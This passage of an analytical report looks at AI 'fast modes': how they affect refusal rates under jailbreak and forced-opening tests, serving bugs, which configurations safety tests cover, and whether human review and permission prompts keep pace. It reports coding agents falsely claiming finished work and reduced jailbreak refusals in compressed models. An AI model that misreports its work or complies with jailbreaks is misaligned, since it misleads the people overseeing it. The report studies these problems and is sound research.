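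Another model, Qwen2.5 3B, became less safe in a harsher test. Kaya took the first eight tokens of a compliant reply from a copy of the model with its refusals removed, then had the model under test continue the reply. The share of replies that an AI judge labelled harmful rose from 18 to 24 per cent, and the increase was larger under human labelling. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

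Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, which on average changed the refusal rates of the two affected models very little. Applying half the real rounding error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often but barely changed a standard measure of how well it predicts text. So the number of bits doesn't predict how refusal rates will change. In Kadadekar's study, AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same Llama model refused about 20 points less often than the original, although the test prompts were different too.

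Only 7 to 35 per cent of replies from Kaya's eight-bit copies matched the original's word for word, depending on the model, and between 3 and 10 per cent of the prompts got a different safety label. The overall rate of harmful replies didn't measurably change. A user who sends one prompt to both speeds and gets a worse answer from the fast one has therefore learned almost nothing about how the two modes compare. A fair comparison needs hundreds of prompts, and a second run at standard speed to measure how much the answers vary anyway.

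Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested a frontier model or a commercial fast mode, and larger models may tolerate rounding better. Their results are most relevant to Xiaomi, which uses a four-bit format called MXFP4. Kaya's MXFP4 copy of Llama complied with jailbreak prompts 16 percentage points less often than the original, while the MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5 hardly changed in the test with a forced opening. Xiaomi compresses only part of its model and retrains it afterwards, so its results may well be better. But its published comparison covers ability, and Kadadekar found that ability scores are a poor guide to refusals.

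### The same model on different services

Outsiders can test an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on many companies' servers. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI services, does this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In its tests, Cerebras is the fastest provider, at about 1,650 tokens a second, roughly 30 times the speed of the slowest. Artificial Analysis also compares the accuracy of the providers' answers on tests of tool use, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents.

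An earlier chart from the same company, which Willison reproduced in August 2025, compared providers' scores on a mathematics competition. Cerebras scored 93.3 per cent, tied for the highest score. Groq, another specialist in fast chips, scored 86.7, Amazon 83.3, Microsoft's Azure 80.0 and one other provider 36.7. In an updated chart in Willison's newsletter, Groq and Azure both scored 93.3. The competition has only 30 questions, so a score of 93.3 is 28 correct answers and 80.0 is 24.

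This is the best independent evidence for the sellers' claim. The fastest service matched the most accurate ones, and the weak scores came mostly from companies that don't specialise in speed. Groq and Azure caught up so completely that their earlier scores suggest faults in their set-up rather than a lasting limit of their hardware. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports similar gaps for Amazon's service on tests of science and of following instructions, with a different provider leading each test. However, the evidence covers one fairly small model and doesn't cover refusals. It shows that Cerebras's chips can run a model without loss, but GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast still needs its own independent test, because Cerebras supplied the one that Er describes.

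Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, found large differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls the gap "widespread". Wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens caused many of the early complaints. Moonshot now publishes tests that providers can run on their own systems in about 15 hours. The tests include long mathematics problems, because short tests can miss damage from lower precision or from faults in the stored record of a conversation.

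Some faults are unrelated to speed. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces errors in Kimi K2's tool use to the templates that turn a conversation into text for the model.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model's name isn't enough to identify what a customer gets. They studied requests made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, their company's service for comparing providers and routing between them. Providers of the same model differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they handled errors. A customer who chose among them could get DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly twice as fast as from DeepSeek itself. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the faster answers were as good.

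### When serving goes wrong

A company can also lower the quality of its own model by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in how the company ran Claude in August and early September 2025, before it sold a fast mode. Anthropic blames all three on bugs and states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers then raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

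The other two bugs involved attempts to make the system faster. An optimisation on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

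Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August. The fix for the misdirected requests reached Amazon Bedrock, the last of the affected services, by 18 September. Anthropic has since made its evaluations more sensitive and planned to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

These cases matter for fast modes because a fast mode is another configuration, and batch size is among the first things a provider would change to create one. A bug that appears only at certain batch sizes could affect the fast mode or the standard mode but not both. Fewer people use the fast mode because it is expensive, so fewer would report a bug in it.

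### Which configuration the safety tests covered

Before a major release, AI companies publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model for safety. A result at standard speed should also hold in a fast mode that uses exact methods and has no bugs. If the fast mode uses lower precision, the company needs to test it separately. Readers therefore need to know which configuration the company tested.

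OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its tests with challenging prompts and its jailbreak tests ran on the model "without system-level safeguards", meaning without the extra filters that protect the public service. The descriptions of those tests don't mention the chips, the numerical precision or the speed setting. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and updated it on 29 September, the day Ultrafast became available for Astra, but the change log entry for that update concerns a new kind of always-on agent, not the new speed.

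The card also shows that configuration affects published results. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the original evaluation with the wrong configuration.

OpenAI's preview of Ultrafast includes praise from customers but no safety results, and Anthropic's guide to its fast mode has no safety results either. OpenAI evaluated Codex-Spark separately before release, even though it had the same safety training as the company's main models. The need for a new evaluation was obvious because Spark is a new model with a new name. It is less obvious for a compressed copy of an existing model, which a company can sell under the old name and with the old system card even though its weights are different.

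## What extra speed adds to what a model can do

If a fast mode leaves a model's output unchanged, it can't solve any problem that the same model couldn't solve at standard speed, given enough time. But it can let the model get more done before a deadline. Suppose a problem takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. At 54 tokens a second the answer arrives after about six minutes, and at 750 it arrives after 27 seconds. If the user needs the answer within a minute, only the fast mode is quick enough.

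Speed can also help when there is no strict deadline, if the user spends the time saved on longer reasoning or extra attempts. How much that helps depends on the kind of task.

### Tasks that don't wait

Most tests of AI agents pause simulated time while the model thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated smartphone on which time keeps running. In one task, the agent messages the user's colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The researchers ran the timed tasks with normal delays and again in an "instant" mode, in which generating text took no simulated time.

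With normal delays, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort completed none of the timed tasks, but in instant mode, which removed the delay, it completed 34.4 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Only the delay changed, so this is direct evidence that speed affects what an agent can achieve. No real service is instant, so these gains are the most that faster output could have given these two 2025 models.

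More reasoning made GPT-5 worse at the timed tasks. It completed 5.2 per cent at minimal effort, 2.3 per cent at low effort and none at high effort. But on tasks that needed a long series of actions and had no deadline, its score rose from 31.9 per cent at minimal effort to 69.2 per cent at high effort. A user who needs an answer by a deadline therefore has to give up some of the model's ability, but gives up less with a fast mode.

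Slow responses hurt performance more in video games. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested models on six games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, which either paused or kept running while the model chose a move. They compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took an average of 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took half a second and picks from a list of permitted moves instead of writing text. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 43.9 in the paused games and Jev 28.3. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 1.5 and Jev to 13.5.

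Pan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at the Standard price, but a fast mode would not have made it quick enough for Snake. Its typical response took 14 seconds, and the snake moves 1.5 squares a second, so the snake had travelled 21 squares by the time the response arrived. Even if the model spent all 14 seconds generating output, doing so 4.5 times as fast would still let the snake move nearly five squares before the response arrived.

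Pan and colleagues also tested a commercial fast product, Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, which averaged 5.95 in the running games. It usually responded in under a second, but in Mario one response in 20 took more than 13 seconds. A late response can end a game, so an agent with deadlines needs even its slowest responses to be quick.

MiMo's delays also had little to do with output speed. It generated an average of 365 tokens over a whole game. At 1,000 tokens a second, the speed Xiaomi advertised for the previous version, generating them would take about 0.4 seconds, less than the typical wait for a single response. Nearly all the waiting must have come from the network, the queue and the time needed to process each prompt. The test doesn't show what the speed setting adds, because Pan and colleagues didn't run the standard version of the same model.

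Speed alone is not enough to play well, either. Open-Jev-2B, a small model that responded in 0.4 seconds, averaged 1.65, hardly better than GPT-6.1 Sol.

A small speed advantage can be enough to win a direct contest. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), language models played the fighting game Street Fighter against each other, and agents that responded 20 per cent sooner consistently beat slower ones. The game needs little strategy, so small models did well as long as they were quick. A fast mode would help a player in such a contest until the opponent had one too.

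### Meeting a deadline without faster output

Developers can also train a model to work within a time limit. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) measured time pressure as the number of tokens a model can generate before the game moves on. The results are easy to apply to fast modes because a model that generates tokens four times as fast gets four times as many per move.

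Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to play the simple games Snake and Frogger. When they trained it on versions that waited for each move, it scored 0.02 in Snake with 50 tokens per move and 0.16 with 200, roughly the gain a fourfold increase in speed would have given it. When they trained it on versions that kept running while it thought, it scored 0.85 with only 50 tokens per move. This second method started with slow games and gradually sped them up. The researchers also showed the model each change on the board while it was still thinking, so that it could abandon an outdated plan.

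In this case, training helped far more than speed did. But the model was small and the games were simple. A large model might gain less from the same training because it already handles such games better.

Another option is to split the work between quick reactions and slower planning. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this combination beat either approach alone in three games. Pan and colleagues moved the slower work to the breaks between games. GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow next time. After two rounds, Jev's average in the running games had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with no change to its speed.

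*Sleep-time Compute* (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary questions by having a model work through a document before the user asks about it. This preparation can replace speed only if someone can predict the task.

### More reasoning or more attempts

Test-time compute is the computing a model does while it answers, rather than during training. A developer can use more of it in sequence, by letting the model reason for longer or check and revise its answer, or in parallel, by generating several answers at once and choosing one.

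Output speed matters most when each step of a task has to wait for the one before. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the time a model spent reasoning, but by less and less until it levelled off. A fast mode therefore improves accuracy most when a deadline would otherwise interrupt the model while it was still making progress. If the model would have finished its useful reasoning anyway, a fast mode only delivers the same answer sooner.

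Fast output matters much less for attempts that run in parallel, because a customer can send several requests at once at standard speed. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the output for four Standard attempts at the 20,000-token job costs $3.20, and all four finish in about the time one would take. Four Ultrafast attempts run one after another take nearly as long, and their output costs $9.60. Xiaomi's claim that speed turns into intelligence relies on attempts that run "in parallel", and Xiaomi gives no measurement of how much its own model's answers improve.

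Paying for speed makes more sense when each attempt can build on the last, as when a programming agent runs its tests, reads the error messages and tries again. But faster generation doesn't shorten the tests. In the earlier example with two minutes of testing, an agent generating 750 tokens a second could make only about three attempts in the time one takes at Standard speed, although it generates tokens 14 times as fast.

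*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that the method that gets the most accuracy from a given amount of computing isn't always the fastest of these methods to reach that accuracy.

The value of extra attempts depends on why the model fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

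If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, four attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 76 per cent. If it instead has a 60 per cent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, its average on a single attempt is still 30 per cent, but four attempts raise that only to 49 per cent, and more attempts can never raise it above 50. Real models are probably closer to the second case, because a model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands it again.

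Someone or something also has to pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can run tests on four versions of a function, but a lawyer has to read all four versions of a legal memo, which may take more time than the fast mode saved.

### How much sooner the whole task is finished

Cerebras's two tests of Ultrafast measured how long whole tasks took. The more useful test was on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. On 31 July 2026, Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at medium reasoning effort, once at standard speed and once on Ultrafast. Er reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast, well short of the 14-fold increase in output speed OpenAI advertised.

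Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, explains the gap. If g is the share of the original time that the model spent generating output, and s is how many times faster generation becomes, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − g) + g/s)

An overall speedup of 5.6 with s = 14 gives g = 0.88, so generation took about 88 per cent of the original time. A task that took 28 minutes at standard speed therefore spent 24.8 minutes on generation and 3.2 minutes on everything else. Ultrafast cuts generation to 1.8 minutes and the whole task to five minutes. Even instant output would leave the other 3.2 minutes, which limits the overall speedup to about 8.7 times.

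This calculation assumes that generation ran 14 times as fast throughout the test, that both runs produced the same number of tokens and that everything else took as long as before. OpenAI advertised "up to" 14 times, so the average may have been lower. If the average was 10 times, generation took 91 per cent of the original time and the ceiling rises to 11.5.

With the same 88 per cent share, the 4.5-fold speed that OpenAI advertised in November would finish the work about 3.2 times sooner.

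In Cerebras's other test, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes to answer the 2,500 very difficult academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Both used "xhigh" reasoning effort, but Cerebras ran Sol in Codex on 10 July and Fable in Claude Code from 13 to 15 July. The sevenfold difference therefore reflects different software, and probably different numbers of tokens, as well as different models. Fable's time is also longer than the 72 hours in those three days, so either the dates are approximate or Cerebras added up the times of questions that ran simultaneously.

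Once output is very fast, reducing the other delays becomes more valuable. In the 28-minute example, halving the 3.2 minutes of other work would cut the Ultrafast time from 5 minutes to 3.4, almost as much as making output instant would.

OpenAI's earlier flagships, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, generated about 65 tokens a second, and the company wanted more than 1,000 from Codex-Spark. According to OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets*, the software that connects the model to the user's tools then became the bottleneck. OpenAI replaced separate requests with a connection that stays open between steps. This and other changes cut the overhead of each exchange by 80 per cent and halved the time to first token. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces Websocket-Based Execution Mode to Reduce Latency in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of up to 40 per cent less waiting in early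 use. OpenAI planned to extend the open connection to all its models, so customers can gain some speed without paying for a fast mode.

### Codex-Spark and its parent model

Codex-Spark is smaller than GPT-5.3-Codex, so a buyer has to weigh the time it saves against any loss of accuracy. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, OpenAI claimed the industry's highest scores for the larger model on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, two tests of programming agents. When OpenAI launched Spark, it claimed only "strong performance" on the same tests, in a fraction of the time. It estimated end-to-end times with the four-part formula given earlier.

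Two readings of the SWE-Bench Pro results give very different speedups. AristoAIStack's *OpenAI Codex Spark* says Spark matched the larger model's accuracy in 2 to 3 minutes instead of 15 to 17, which would make it at least five times as fast. Hacker News commenter nvanlandschoot compared points on OpenAI's chart where the two models had similar accuracy and got a speedup of only 1.37 times.

Both readings are informal, but the commenter's method is better because the larger model can also work faster at a lower reasoning effort. Comparing Spark with the larger model's slowest setting makes Spark look better than it is. If the 1.37 figure is right, Spark's much higher output speed saved little time, either because Spark needed many more tokens to reach the same accuracy or because tools and other delays took up most of the time.

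Spark may do better on simple work. A programmer who replied to nvanlandschoot found it about five times faster than Claude Code on roughly a dozen well-specified tasks, with no obvious loss of quality, but found Claude better on ambiguous problems. This was one person's experience with models from two companies, so it is weak evidence of how Spark compares with its parent model.

Buyers could use the same method to judge whether a fast mode improves scores enough to justify its price. For a given deadline, they would compare the flagship's best score in fast mode with its best score at standard speed and lower effort, and with a smaller model's best score.

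### How time limits affect test scores

Pan and colleagues list 14 earlier agent benchmarks. In nine of them, nothing changes while the model is thinking, so a faster mode of the same model should get the same score unless the whole test has a time limit. If the tester does set a limit, the result depends on whether it restricts time, tokens or money.

The table shows how much output GPT-6.2 Astra could generate under each kind of limit. It uses November's prices and the speeds estimated earlier, 67 tokens a second for Standard and 300 for Ultrafast. It leaves out the cost of input and the time spent running tools.

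| Limit | Standard | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | About 240,000 tokens | About 1,080,000 tokens |
| 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| $10 | 250,000 tokens | About 83,000 tokens |

The same fast mode could therefore look better, equal or worse depending on which limit a test uses. Some tests combine several limits. Gaia2 stops an agent after 200 steps or when time runs out, and caps each turn at 16,000 tokens. Faster output doesn't help an agent that reaches the step limit first.

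These choices also affect safety tests. AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that Codex-Spark did not reach these levels, but its announcement didn't give the time, token or cost limits of the tests it relied on.

For a danger with no deadline, such as help designing a weapon over several months, a test at standard speed with a generous token limit should cover the fast mode too. But if an attack has to succeed before someone notices it, a one-hour test at standard speed could underrate what the model can do in an hour on Ultrafast. Testers can avoid this by using the fastest mode customers can buy. They could also allow 4.5 hours at standard speed for every hour they want to simulate, although this would give the agent too much time for running tools.

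## Whether people can still review the work

A faster model gets more done in an hour, but someone still has to decide whether the results are right. If that person works no faster than before, each result either waits longer for review or gets less attention.

### Reading speed

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University, estimated the average in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) from 190 studies with 18,573 participants.

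At 750 tokens a second, a model writes about 560 words a second, some 140 times the average reading rate, so one minute of output would take well over two hours to read. Even at Standard speed, a model writes ten times as fast as the average person reads. Practice can't close the gap, because according to a review that Brysbaert cites, nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

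The peak rate overstates the problem, because models pause while tools run. A model that generates 750 tokens a second averages 136, or 26 times reading speed, over the 20,000-token job described earlier, which includes two minutes of tests. Reviewers also read the results rather than everything the model generates, much of which is reasoning, commands and abandoned attempts. The finished change may be only a few dozen lines long.

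Few people try to read fast output as it arrives. In *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how people watch AI-written code appear on screen, participants found very fast output unreadable, and one preferred "to fully render and then read it". Reading afterwards works for a finished piece of text or code, but not for an agent that deletes files or sends messages as it goes, because it has already acted by the time anyone reads the record.

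Review also takes longer than reading. Someone who checks a code change has to work out how it affects other parts of the program, and the agent's own summary is not a safe substitute. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 41 per cent said they often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken. Another 39 per cent often got output that looked plausible but was wrong. (The same developers were mostly happy with their agents, and 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload.)

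### How a review queue grows

Finished work usually joins a queue. The simplest model of one is the M/M/1 queue, in which items arrive at random and a single reviewer takes them in order, spending longer on some than on others. On average,

days from arrival to completed review = 1 / (items the reviewer can handle per day − items arriving per day)

The table applies the formula to a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day.

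| Arrivals per day | Average time per item | Average number of items in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.8 | 5 days | 49 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The delay rises so steeply because a reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and a reviewer close to full capacity has few quiet mornings in which to catch up. If 12 items arrive each day and the reviewer can clear 10, the backlog reaches 40 items after 20 working days, which is four full days of work.

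A fast mode lengthens this queue only if it causes more items to arrive. In the earlier example, generating 750 tokens a second instead of 54 saves nearly six minutes per job. A developer who does three such jobs a day saves about 17 minutes, or 3.6 per cent of an eight-hour day. If every developer on a team used that time to produce more, a reviewer who had been getting 9.5 items a day would get 9.84, and the average time to get an item reviewed would eventually rise from two days to about six. A reviewer who had been getting eight items a day would hardly notice the change.

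In the model, reviewers take as much care with a long queue as with a short one. Real reviewers can keep up by looking less closely, and the formula can't represent this.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied company records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

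Not all of that increase came from AI. Developers started using the tools at different times, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

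The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. In the queue model, doubling the load would overwhelm any reviewer who had been using more than half of their capacity.

The company avoided the backlog mainly by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that automated reviewers examined rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

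Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Yet the usual signs of trouble didn't appear. The merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

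Stable revert rates are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers tend to undo badly broken changes quickly, but they are poor evidence that quality held up. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Revert rates therefore miss undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. If people look at less of the code, they may also notice fewer of its faults. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had loosened the reviews that decide what gets merged. He et al. similarly found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out hidden problems.

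The study measures the effect of more work, not of faster output. Its records don't show who used a fast mode, and the first fast mode went on sale less than three months before the records end. The company placed no limit on AI spending and still needed ten months to reach its target. A fast mode would put similar pressure on reviewers only if it led to a similar increase in the volume of work.

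Other projects show a more uneven pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public AI projects of 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused most of it. Among "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, though it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they had such agents.

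Automated review tools haven't clearly reduced the burden on reviewers. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review tools improved quality and speed, but those who used them reported no less difficulty keeping up. The software company StrongDM has dropped human review altogether and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

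### Approving without reading

Agents can also ask for permission before they act. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

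Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers worked in a test environment and would probably have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. The test environment doesn't explain why they got worse as the session went on. Fatigue might, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly.

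A faster agent will tire people sooner if fatigue comes from the number of permission prompts, but speed hardly matters if it comes from the hours spent at the desk. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two causes. An agent that asks for permission once every 2,000 tokens reaches its fiftieth prompt after 100,000 tokens. Generating those tokens takes 31 minutes at Standard speed and a little over two minutes at 750 tokens a second, not counting time for tools and the user's replies.

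Users are much more critical when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, and they reject 39 per cent of plans. People seem to think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones. Output speed also doesn't change how long a plan takes to review, since the agent waits for the user's answer before it starts work. But agents don't always follow their plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on oversight, describes experienced developers who treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Relying on tests is particularly risky with Codex-Spark, which doesn't run them unless the user asks.

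Many users have switched the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of active command-line users had set up a rule that in effect let the agent run any command.

An earlier Anthropic study found that people let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users do this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the figure passes 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

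Watching a model for mistakes helps only if the user has time to step in. The typical turn in that study lasted 45 seconds. If generation took 88 per cent of that time, as in Cerebras's test of office tasks, a fast mode with 2.5 times the output speed would shorten the turn to about 21 seconds. The user would then have about half as long to notice a mistake and stop it.

However, some interruptions have nothing to do with oversight. In 17 per cent of cases, users stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. A fast mode should prevent some of these interruptions, so fewer interruptions wouldn't by themselves mean that users were supervising a fast agent less.

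### Time pressure and delayed advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. Psychologists have long suspected that people do this more when they are in a hurry, and two experiments partly support this.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) had 28 participants assess tissue images alone and then with an AI's advice, with and without a time limit. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment, and the time limit didn't change that rate. But the time limit did increase how far they moved towards the AI's answer, from 0.49 to 0.55 on the study's measure, and from 0.58 to 0.65 in the cases where the AI misled them.

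*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) tested whether delaying an AI's advice helps. Some participants saw the AI's answer at once, while others had to give their own answer first. Without time pressure, the order made no measurable difference. Under time pressure, participants who saw the advice at once answered faster (43 seconds against 66 in one comparison) and followed wrong advice more often. Overall accuracy was similar, presumably because people who follow an AI more readily also benefit more when it is right.

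In both experiments the researchers controlled how much time people had. A fast mode sets no time limit, so its effect depends on whether users feel hurried. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One explained that "we will be behind" without AI tools because others use them. That pressure from competitors and colleagues would exist at any output speed.

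The closest thing to a direct test of speed is *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), which varied the wait before an answer began. The researchers asked 240 people to complete three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first token appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest of the text followed at 25 tokens a second for everyone.

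The length of the delay didn't measurably change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied text. The same model wrote all the answers, but people who waited only two seconds rated them less thoughtful, at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. The two-second group also rated the answers less useful than the nine-second group did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

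If fast answers seem less thoughtful, people might check them more carefully. The experiment gives no sign that they did, but the researchers didn't plant errors to test whether people would catch them. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that people in research on other algorithms showed the opposite attitude, judging slowly generated predictions to be less accurate and relying on them less. Both attitudes would mislead people using a fast mode, because its speed depends on what the customer paid, not on how carefully the model worked.

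### The case for shorter waits

Companies that sell fast inference argue that it helps people pay attention. In OpenAI's announcement of Ultrafast, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street says it lets developers work "in a more focused and productive way" alongside the models. Like Jeffrey Wang's remark quoted earlier, this is a commercial testimonial, but independent research supports part of the argument.

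People turn to other things while they wait. In *From Tokens to Structure*, one participant described switching to another tab or a paper "nearly all the time", but admitted that "staying focused on one task is a lot better". *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) found that people who leave during a short wait end up monitoring two things at once, because the agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Sidecar, a tool that showed them relevant material beside the agent's work, reduced the time they spent away from that work.

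Records of developers' activity in their editors point the same way, though less clearly. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that the number of times AI users switched back to their editor from other windows rose by an average of 6.4 each month, while it fell by 7.6 for developers who didn't use AI. The AI users may have differed in other ways. In a survey, about as many developers said AI had reduced their switching as said it had increased it.

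Tan and colleagues explain that usability guidelines put the limit of a waiting person's attention at roughly 10 seconds. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who work on important commercial software mostly give agents small tasks that take "a few dozen seconds to a minute". If generation accounts for 88 per cent of the time, a one-minute task would take 19 seconds at 4.5 times the output speed and 11 seconds at 14 times. The fastest modes could therefore make such tasks almost short enough for people to stay and watch. A 20-minute task would still take more than six minutes at 4.5 times the speed, which is long enough for people to turn to something else.

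Shorter waits might also help people review the work more thoroughly. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which adding half a second of delay to every action in a data-analysis tool made people explore less of the data and notice less in it. Reviewers may likewise ask an agent more questions, such as what a line of code does, if they get the answers immediately. This is the best argument that a fast mode could improve oversight, although the experiment didn't involve a language model.

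But people can stay with a task without thinking about it. Some of the people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* responded to the AI steadily, but mostly with "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed. The sellers also don't expect users to stop running agents in parallel. Er recommends Ultrafast for the most important problems and Standard for routine tasks that run in parallel, and the results of those routine tasks would still pile up for someone to review. None of these studies compared how many mistakes people caught when supervising the same agent at two output speeds.

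Reviewers may be able to get quick answers and still make decisions more slowly. Earlier research reviewed by Tan and colleagues found that well-designed pauses helped people tell good advice from bad and made them less dependent on AI. A pause just before someone approves a change might help, while a pause before the agent answers a reviewer's question would only slow the review. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) proposes judging each pause by how much it delays the work, how much attention it demands and what chance it gives someone to intervene. It also warns that intervening late can have greater drawbacks than intervening early. The proposal draws on 20 academic and industry sources about slower software development, but the paper does not test it.

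### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's decisions and stop it safely. The precautions have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

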